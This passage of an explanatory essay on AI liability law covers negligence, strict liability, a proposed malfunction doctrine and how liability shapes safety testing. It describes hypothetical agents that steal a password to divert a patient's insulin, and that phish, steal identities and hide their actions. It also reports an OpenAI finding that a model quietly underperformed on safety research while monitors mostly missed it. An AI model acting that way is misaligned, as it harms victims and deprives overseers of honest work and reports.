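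Courts have also generally refused to apply the rule to companies that sell dangerous products. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a gun case, Oregon's Supreme Court required the danger to come from the activity itself and not from someone's misuse of the product. A developer whose customer uses a model to commit a crime would probably escape strict liability on this ground, but a developer that loses control of its own agents might not. Even then, Porcaro accepts that courts have traditionally applied the rule to injuries and property damage, not to stolen data or financial loss.

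A legislature could remove these obstacles. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable. Victims could sue individually or in class actions within six years of discovering their injury. Developers could not avoid liability through waivers or shift the cost to other companies. Victims could still bring negligence and product liability claims.

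### Ramakrishnan's objections to strict liability

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would withhold useful abilities. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. With invented figures, each answer is worth $10 in total and causes $2 of expected harm, because a few people will use the information to hurt themselves. The developer earns 50 cents per answer. Under strict liability it loses an average of $1.50 per answer, so it trains the chatbot to refuse, even though each answer does $8 more good than harm. Under negligence, it owes nothing as long as answering is reasonable.

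Weil wants the government to subsidise AI development that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's loss on each answer. Only a subsidy for a particular kind of answer would do that, and such a scheme would be very hard to run for everything a general-purpose model can do. This argument is convincing for medical advice, but less so for an ability that is useful to a few people and could kill thousands.

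The economist Joshua Gans modelled AI services that help both hackers and defenders. According to the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026), compensating victims weakens defence and raises attackers' profits. In one version of the model, a monopoly provider should sometimes bear part of the cost of the harm, but never all of it if the service is worth providing.

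Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability works badly when a developer could not pay for the harm it caused. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways. The safer way creates a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the more profitable way creates a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a jury might decide that the developer was careful because it chose the safer release, which would save it from bankruptcy.

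That incentive depends on whether a jury can recognise the safer release, which is hard when tests are weak. Because a major disaster could bankrupt a company before it paid full damages, Weil proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the risk of such a disaster, while the company can still pay.

Another commentator, writing in AI Frontiers, thinks it is too early to rely heavily on tort law of any kind, because judges without technical expertise could shape a technology that nobody yet fully understands. Weil argues that the same uncertainty favors tort law, because regulators must agree on the danger before they can write rules, while courts can wait until someone is hurt. His argument supports strict liability better than negligence, since a jury in a negligence case still has to estimate how large the risk looked before the harm occurred.

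Some scholars would use different rules for different kinds of AI. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on the use and the type of harm. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, proposes a federal scheme, modelled on workers' compensation, for certain injuries. It would pay fixed benefits and replace state tort claims for those injuries, so victims would not have to argue about how well the developer had tested its model.

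### The malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan proposes to help victims by changing negligence law instead of replacing it. Courts already let juries infer carelessness from some accidents, under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, or "the thing speaks for itself". In the classic English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. He did not have to explain how the warehouse's owner had been careless, because barrels don't usually fall on people unless someone has been careless.

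The malfunction doctrine would extend this inference to an AI model that clearly misbehaved. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had been careful. The plaintiff would still have to show that the model caused the harm.

A court could ask whether the model's behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or whether it clearly violates safety expectations. It could also ask whether the model departed from the developer's own specific intentions. Developers often publish these intentions in a document describing how their models should behave. A company that wrote "never use a password the customer has not supplied" would make it easier to prove a malfunction if its model used one.

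The proposal's weakness is that careful developers' models may malfunction too. Suppose 10% of developers are careless and all developers' models get equal use. A malfunction then probably comes from a careless developer only if careless developers' models malfunction more than nine times as often as everyone else's. Nobody has measured that ratio. Cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests differ almost eightyfold between models, so a ratio above nine is possible, but those models differ in many ways besides the care their developers took.

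Ramakrishnan reasons that after a clear malfunction, the developer probably either skipped a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. He calls this powerful but not conclusive evidence of negligence. His reasoning does not cover the failures that concern Weil most, which no available precaution would have revealed. In those cases, a jury using the malfunction doctrine might hold a careful developer liable, which would be close to strict liability.

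The doctrine still has a good practical justification, because the victim may have only a chat log. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a case about a waitress hurt by an exploding bottle, Justice Roger Traynor similarly argued that an injured person seldom knows enough about how a company makes its product to identify what went wrong.

### One theft under five rules

During an insulin shortage, a clinic asks an AI agent to find new supplies. The agent finds a courier company's password online, logs in, and redirects a parcel of insulin addressed to a diabetic man. He runs out and ends up in hospital. The clinic knew nothing about the theft. The developer had released the agent in January 2027 after it passed every standard test without stealing anything. The man sues the developer.

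In negligence, the clean record is good evidence of care, but under *The T.J. Hooper* it is not conclusive. The man's best argument may be about the agent's design rather than its testing. The developer could have blocked the agent from using passwords its customer had not supplied, which would have prevented the theft whether or not anyone could predict it. If such a block was cheap and practical, he has a good case. If it would have made the agent useless, he must argue that releasing the agent at all was careless.

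The same block could serve as the safer alternative in an American design-defect claim, if the court treats the agent as a product. In some states the man could argue instead that nobody expects a purchasing agent to steal. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* criticises the Restatement for largely abandoning this consumer-expectations test. The Restatement defines a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended. That idea developed around physical goods, such as a bottle whose crack clearly departs from its design, and it is harder to apply to an agent that steals because its training may have produced that behaviour.

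Europe's 2024 directive is the existing rule most favourable to the man. He can claim for his injury, and the court may presume a defect because the agent obviously malfunctioned during ordinary use. The developer could not establish the development-risk defence merely by showing that the agent passed the standard tests. Even if the developer could prove that no accessible method would have revealed the defect, the court would have to decide whether general knowledge that agents sometimes break rules defeats the defence, as knowledge of infected blood did in the English hepatitis case.

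Section 20 would probably not help the man, because buying medical supplies does not normally create a highly significant risk of physical harm. He would easily reach the jury under the malfunction doctrine, since taking the parcel would be a crime if a person did it. The developer could then use its clean test record to argue that it had been careful.

| Rule | Effect of the clean test record | Likely result for the man |
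|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Good evidence of care | Uncertain; depends on whether a practical safeguard was missing |
| American design defect | Relevant where the court weighs risks and alternatives; little use under consumer expectations | Varies by state |
| 2024 European directive | Not enough for the development-risk defence | Probably wins |
| Section 20 | Irrelevant | Probably loses |
| Malfunction doctrine (proposed) | The developer's main defence | Reaches the jury, which could decide either way |

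The man would have a much weaker legal claim if the agent had taken $40,000 from his bank account instead of his insulin. Negligence law rarely covers purely financial loss, section 20 covers physical harm, and the European directive does not list stolen money among the losses it compensates. Ramakrishnan proposes a separate reform for such cases, a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. The American Law Institute's project focuses on bodily injury and property damage, so it may not address such cases.

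A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design, which was pending in 2025, would go further. Weil gives the example of a user who asks an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. Under the bill, the victims would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a person did it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. If they proved both, the original developer would have to pay, however well it had tested the model.

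## How does liability affect what laboratories choose to research?

Liability gives AI developers a reason to test, because a company that skipped an obvious test may have to pay for the resulting harm. It also discourages testing, because a company that finds a danger creates evidence against itself. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how often victims win against developers that never tested. No known study has measured either effect on AI safety research, so the best evidence comes from chemicals, medical devices and social media.

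### Why it can pay not to know

Suppose a developer wonders whether months of daily conversation with its chatbot make some users depressed. Depression has many causes, so a user who sued today would struggle to prove that the chatbot caused theirs. If the developer then studies 20,000 users and finds an effect, the user's lawyer can cite the study as evidence that the chatbot can cause depression and that the developer knew. If the developer changed nothing, the lawyer can also ask for punitive damages.

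Publishing the study raises the standard of care for every developer. Competitors can no longer claim the danger was unknown, and a plaintiff can accuse any developer, including the company that invented the method, of failing to use it on a later model.

*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) describes how liability discourages safety research in the chemical industry. American courts require the victim to prove that a chemical can cause the disease. That takes scientific studies, which neither victims nor the government are likely to pay for, so a manufacturer that does no research is hard to sue, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

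A manufacturer can't count on its research to protect it from liability. Some states excuse a company whose testing was state of the art, but others don't, and plaintiffs usually choose where to sue. Even in a state that allows this defence, a jury may decide that the testing fell slightly short. The company then loses the defence, and the plaintiff can still use the research against the company.

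Wagner reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce, a figure from a 1984 National Research Council survey. This shows that manufacturers did little testing, but not that liability was the reason. Wagner also blames weak regulation. By the end of 1983, the Environmental Protection Agency had required testing for only 4% of new chemicals.

Some ignorance is unavoidable. Researchers would need about three million exposed animals, and three million more for comparison, to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, so nobody runs the experiment. But a large AI developer can afford the $6 million that three million simulated conversations cost in the earlier example, so more of its ignorance is a choice. Simulated users may not behave like real ones, however.

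Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is especially serious for AI because the companies that build frontier models have most of the expertise needed to study them. He cites the law professor Margaret Berger, who explained in 1997 why a company might conclude that "it is not in the corporation's best interest to test and disclose". He adds that regulators push car and chemical makers to investigate risks, while AI developers face no comparable pressure. That is truer in the United States than in Europe, where the AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models.

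Wagner limits her argument to injuries that appear long after exposure, because immediate ones are usually easier to trace. It therefore doesn't fit every AI harm. If a chatbot encourages a suicide, the chat log is evidence whether or not the developer tested for this risk. Not testing protects the developer more when the harm is gradual, like depression or emotional dependence.

A developer is also harder to hold liable when nobody can tell which model was involved. Ramakrishnan points out that the victim of a cyberattack may be unable to prove that the attacker used a particular open-weight model, whereas a company that hosts its model can log what users do. The need to prove causation therefore favors open-weight release, the riskier kind. Negligence law partly offsets this, because a jury can find that the developer was careless to release the weights.

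### When does testing pay?

In an example with invented numbers, a new model has a 2% chance of having a danger that would cause a $1 billion loss. A $1 million test finds half of such dangers, and each one it finds costs $300 million to fix. A court holds the developer liable 20% of the time if it tested but missed the danger, and with probability *q* if it never tested.

| Expected cost to the developer | If it tests | If it doesn't |
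|---|---|---|
| Test | $1 million | none |
| Repairs | 1% × $300 million = $3 million | none |
| Damages | 1% × 20% × $1 billion = $2 million | 2% × *q* × $1 billion = $20 million × *q* |
| Total | $6 million | $20 million × *q* |

Testing saves the developer money only if *q* is more than 30%. It is worthwhile for society at any *q*, because the test and repairs cost $4 million and prevent $10 million of expected harm.

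Making the test free would lower the threshold only to 25%. The larger expense is the repair that would follow a bad result. If untested developers lose 20% of the time, an undiscovered danger costs the company $200 million in expected damages, which is less than the $300 million repair. Once the company knows about the danger, it has to make the repair, because a jury would probably make it pay the full $1 billion and perhaps punitive damages too.

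The threshold also depends on how courts treat developers that tested and missed something. It would fall to 20% if courts always excused these developers, and rise to 40% if test records helped plaintiffs so much that the developers lost 40% of the time.

Kierans and colleagues expect good records to help responsible developers. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that thoroughly documenting how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its liability. This research reports expert opinion and doesn't compare verdicts. Nuclear operators also can't avoid scrutiny by choosing not to investigate. The same paper describes "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster. Organisations can therefore avoid bad news even when lawsuits aren't their main concern.

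Nobody knows what *q* is for AI developers. It could be close to zero if courts strictly applied the more-likely-than-not rule on causation, because a plaintiff couldn't show that a skipped test that finds only half of dangers would probably have prevented the harm. Relaxing this rule would compensate more victims and give developers more reason to test.

The example leaves out other reasons a developer may have to test, such as protecting its users or reputation or improving the product. A developer with strong enough reasons of this kind would test even if *q* were zero.

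### Would strict liability remove the problem?

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) models how liability affects a company's decision to learn about a danger. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises the result. Strict liability gives companies the right incentive to learn, because they pay for the harm whether or not they knew about the danger. Under negligence, the result depends on the details of the rule, such as whether a company can be liable for failing to learn about a risk as well as for failing to act on it. In a related model by Louis Kaplow and Shavell, negligence can lead companies to spend too much on information, because meeting the standard frees them from liability altogether.

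Wagner objects that Shavell assumes victims can get the evidence they need from someone other than the company. In the example above, a developer under strict liability would pay whenever the victim could prove causation. If victims always could, the developer would test, because its expected cost would be $14 million with testing and $20 million without. If victims could prove causation only 30% of the time, it would not test, because its expected cost would be $7 million with testing and $6 million without. Testing lowers the developer's expected cost only if victims can prove causation more than 40% of the time.

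Test records could make causation easier to prove. If they raised the victim's chance of proving it from 50% to 70%, testing would cost the developer $11 million and not testing $10 million. Ramakrishnan therefore considers strict liability a partial solution at most. He adds that a company would still fear what its records showed about its conduct, which could lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering.

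Insurance can also discourage developers from testing their models. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe, with no expected claims, or dangerous, with $100 million of expected claims. If nobody knows which it is, an insurer might charge $50 million. If the developer runs a test and the insurer sees the result, the premium becomes either zero or $100 million. A small company might prefer to pay a certain $50 million, even if the test would save it a few million dollars by showing which precautions it needed. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that this can happen under both strict liability and negligence. The effect should be weaker for a large developer that could easily afford the higher premium.

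Very large claims can also distort research. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing a ruinous judgment may "gamble for resurrection" by racing to build a more profitable model before the case ends. The company survives if the gamble succeeds, and loses little more than it already stood to lose if the gamble causes a second disaster. The developer would probably move money from safety research to whatever could produce revenue fastest.

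### Why copying can be safer than inventing

Liability may also influence which tests developers invent. Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein argue in *Torts and Innovation* (2008) that courts' reliance on custom penalises innovators and rewards companies that copy conventional technology. Suppose every chatbot developer uses the same self-harm evaluation, and one invents a better replacement. If it switches and a user dies, the family's lawyer can tell the jury that the company abandoned a test all its competitors used. The developer could protect itself by running both tests, but it would have to pay for both as well as for the research. A competitor that keeps only the old test has a simpler defence and spends nothing on research.

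This disadvantage is probably modest for AI developers. Hurwitz and Lu found that compliance with a standard almost never decides a technology case, so copying offers only limited protection. An innovator can also show the jury evidence that its new test catches more faults. The argument would be stronger in a field such as medicine, where courts have traditionally deferred to custom.

*Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care* (Gibson, 2008), which also uses medicine as its main example, explains how excessive caution can become a legal requirement. Because nobody knows exactly how much care a jury will expect, companies that want to avoid liability do a little more than they think necessary. If 20 days of testing is reasonable, they might each do 25. Once everyone does 25, that looks like ordinary care, and a company that still wants a safety margin has to do 30.

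Frontier developers show few signs of this cycle so far. Competition pushes them to release models sooner, and the Raine family alleges that OpenAI did this with GPT-4o. If liability pressure grew, though, developers might run more of the tests that juries already recognise and do less research on new ones. They could then spend more on testing without learning much more about their models.

A developer's inventions may also increase its liability for models it has already released. In *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (1998), Omri Ben-Shahar examined hindsight liability, under which a court judges a product by what people know at the time of the trial. This rule gives a developer a good reason to look for hidden dangers before release, since it can't later argue that nobody knew about them. After release, the incentive can reverse. A developer with ten models in use might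 avoid inventing a test that would reveal faults in all ten, because every injured user could then rely on that test in court.

Most American states reject hindsight liability, but Europe's new product liability directive could have a similar effect on hosted models. The development-risk defence now depends partly on what could be discovered while the developer still controlled the model. A developer that invents and publishes a better test could therefore lose the defence for later injuries.

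### What happened to innovation in other industries?

Economists have measured how liability affects research and development (R&D) in general, though not research into dangers specifically. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared manufacturers with different liability costs. Higher costs were associated with more product innovation when liability costs were low or moderate, but with less when they were very high. For the average firm in the sample, liability raised R&D intensity by 15%.

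One explanation is that a company worried about lawsuits over a product's design will pay to improve the design, but will abandon the product if it expects the claims to be too large. Other differences between the industries compared may explain some of the result, and the data come from manufacturing in the early 1980s.

In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo used a sudden change in liability to get clearer evidence. Around 1990, patients began suing the suppliers of materials used in medical implants, including DuPont, whose Teflon was in some jaw implants. The manufacturer of the jaw implants had gone bankrupt, so the patients looked for someone else who could pay. Implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business, and some stopped selling to implant makers.

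Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical technologies, before and after the lawsuits against suppliers of implant materials. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others, while the suppliers' patenting of polymers did not change significantly. In 1998, Congress passed a law that protected these suppliers from most such claims.

Something similar could happen in AI if a developer earned $100,000 a year from a hospital chatbot but risked a $50 million claim. The developer might refuse medical customers, and smaller companies would then lose the model they needed to build and test medical tools. Patent counts don't show whether companies stopped investigating dangers, however, and fewer implant patents could also mean fewer unsafe implants.

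### Have technology companies avoided damaging research?

A more relevant example is Project Mercury, a 2020 Meta study that Reuters described in November 2025 in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*. According to the filings, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta then called off further work. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

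A month earlier, Judge Yvonne Williams had ruled in the District of Columbia's suit against Meta that the company could not keep certain communications secret under attorney-client privilege. She found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove parts of their work on harm to teenagers in order to limit the company's liability. Meta called the discussions routine and said nobody had deleted any findings.

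If Williams's account is right, fear of liability influenced research at a large technology company. One company's conduct doesn't show how common this is, and neither the ruling nor the Project Mercury filings concerned a frontier AI model.

AI developers still publish findings that could hurt them in court. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI framed it as capabilities research. OpenAI also reported that its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

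Plaintiffs, including the Raine family and California, already cite OpenAI's own reports in their complaints. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra findings while it faced many lawsuits, so the threat of liability has not stopped it from disclosing serious problems. But nobody outside the company can tell what it chose not to study or publish.

The claims that liability has reduced AI safety research and that it has increased it are both inferences from other industries. A researcher could test these claims by comparing the studies that laboratories proposed, approved and published before and after the first major lawsuits, but only the laboratories have those records.

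### Can the rules of evidence make research safer?

One possible remedy is to limit how plaintiffs can use what a company learns. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 already limits how they can use safety improvements made after an accident as evidence. Without it, companies might leave a fault in place for fear that fixing it would look like an admission.

Rule 407 protects a repair but usually not the research behind it. Federal appeals courts have held that investigations and tests after an accident are not repairs, so plaintiffs may use them. Suppose a user dies, and the developer then discovers that its safeguards weaken in long conversations and retrains the model. The family can't use the retraining to prove negligence, but may be able to use the study that led to it.

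The rule covers only improvements made after the plaintiff's own injury. If the developer fixes a fault in one model in March but leaves it in another, and a user of the second model dies in May, that user's family can cite the March repair. A company with many models and users therefore gets less protection than the maker of a machine that injures one person.

California's version of the rule is narrower still, because the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974) that it does not apply to strict liability claims. The court thought a mass manufacturer was unlikely to refuse to improve a product, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of the improvement from a jury. The coordinated ChatGPT cases in San Francisco include strict liability claims, so OpenAI may have little protection there against evidence of changes it made after a user's death.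 If the court's reasoning is right, though, OpenAI would have made those changes even without that protection.

A privilege for self-criticism would keep a company's internal safety analysis out of lawsuits. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal trial court refused to let a plaintiff see the minutes of meetings where hospital staff reviewed patient care. The judge thought doctors would stop speaking frankly if lawyers could use their criticism in malpractice suits.

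Courts have been reluctant to extend this protection to ordinary companies. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to apply it to routine safety reviews made before an accident, reasoning that companies already have good reasons to carry out such reviews, including avoiding lawsuits. The privilege is therefore unlikely to protect AI developers' evaluations.

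Congress could create a narrower version. A 2005 statute protects analyses that hospitals prepare for registered patient safety organisations, but it leaves the patient's medical records available. An AI equivalent might protect a developer's analysis of an incident if the developer shared it with an approved safety body, while plaintiffs could still obtain the chat logs and original test results.

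A broader privilege could do more harm than good. A company could discover a danger, leave it in place and hide the proof from the jury. It would also make it harder for plaintiffs in negligence suits to find evidence of careless decisions and make it public. Ramakrishnan cites a summary of several empirical studies that found the reputational damage from such publicity deters companies more than the money they have to pay.

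### Can the law make companies look?

A more direct remedy is to increase the liability of companies that don't test their products. *Causation in Government Regulation and Toxic Torts* (Pierce, 1998) describes two proposals from 1997. Under Berger's, someone exposed to a chemical would have to prove that she had an injury it might cause and that the company had not adequately tested it or warned about it. The company would then have to prove that its chemical was not the cause, and its managers, directors and shareholders could be personally liable without limit. Wagner's proposal would also shift the burden of proof to a company that had not done basic testing, but it would give immunity to one that had run comprehensive tests and found the product safe.

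In the earlier example, either rule would probably push *q* well above 30%. Pierce accepts that liability discourages testing, perhaps substantially, but argues that courts can't judge whether testing was adequate. He imagines a man with cancer who drank orange juice and coffee every morning. Both contain natural substances that cause cancer in rodents, so the man could sue the producers of both.

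A jury would then have to decide how much testing orange juice needs. Pierce notes that the cheapest useful laboratory test cost less than $10,000, while developing and testing a new drug cost an average of $231 million. In AI cases, juries would face a similar choice between a one-day benchmark and six months of expert red-teaming. A depressed person who had used four chatbots could sue all four developers. Berger's and Wagner's rules would work better with a specific minimum test that developers knew about in advance.

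Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that lose a lawsuit if they had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired competent, independent investigators. In some catastrophic cases, directors and officers could be personally liable. This proposal avoids Pierce's orange-juice problem because the plaintiff must first win an ordinary claim. But the penalty therefore never applies when nobody can prove what caused the harm, which is when ignorance protects the company best.

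*When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2022) builds on Alexandra Lahav's idea of a "knowledge remedy" to propose that tort law should produce the missing research. In an AI case, a court might order a chatbot company to pay for an independent study of heavy users. The study could help later victims even if the first plaintiff could not prove that the chatbot had harmed him.

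Mandatory tests would work before anyone was hurt. A developer that must run a test can't save money by staying ignorant of what it would reveal, though it could still choose a weak version or avoid looking for dangers the law doesn't mention. Wagner (2004) warns that a law can make matters worse if it doesn't require companies to assess harm but imposes extra regulation on those that do. California's SB 53 poses a milder form of this risk because it gives companies a reason to promise less testing.

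Ramakrishnan concludes that changing liability alone is unlikely to overcome the incentive to stay ignorant. He wants the law to require frontier developers to investigate and reduce risks, and to give government officials or independent firms the power to check that they do. That would probably help most with gradual harms and untraceable attacks, where the threat of a lawsuit is weakest.

### Outside researchers and embedded evaluators

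A developer gains less by refusing to look for a danger if outsiders can find it. Outside researchers need legal protection, because a company's terms of service may forbid the attacks they want to try. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks developers to promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith. Brundage and colleagues want similar protection for auditors who follow established good practice. They also warn against creating a liability gap, which could arise if a developer escaped liability by relying on a careless audit while the auditor was immune.

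Outsiders who depend on a developer's permission may hesitate to criticise it. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of the large laboratories founded many of the leading testing organisations, and that some testers may still own shares in those laboratories. These ties could also make it hard for an injured person to find an expert witness who understands frontier models and is willing to testify against their developers.

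Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some outsiders much closer access in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

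Embedded evaluators could weaken a company's incentive to stay ignorant of dangers. They may notice a danger that the company would rather not study, and their published reports make it harder for the company to claim later that it didn't know. A court might also want to see the unredacted evidence behind a report. Redactions have limited what the public can learn from METR's October assessment of Anthropic.

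The comparison with bank examiners overstates the power of current AI assessors. Bank examiners have legal authority to inspect a bank without its consent, while METR and the other assessors work by agreement. A developer that expected an evaluator's findings to cost it $1 billion in court could narrow the next agreement or decline to renew it. Ramakrishnan's proposed penalty for failing to hire independent investigators would make that choice more expensive, but no legislature is known to have adopted it.
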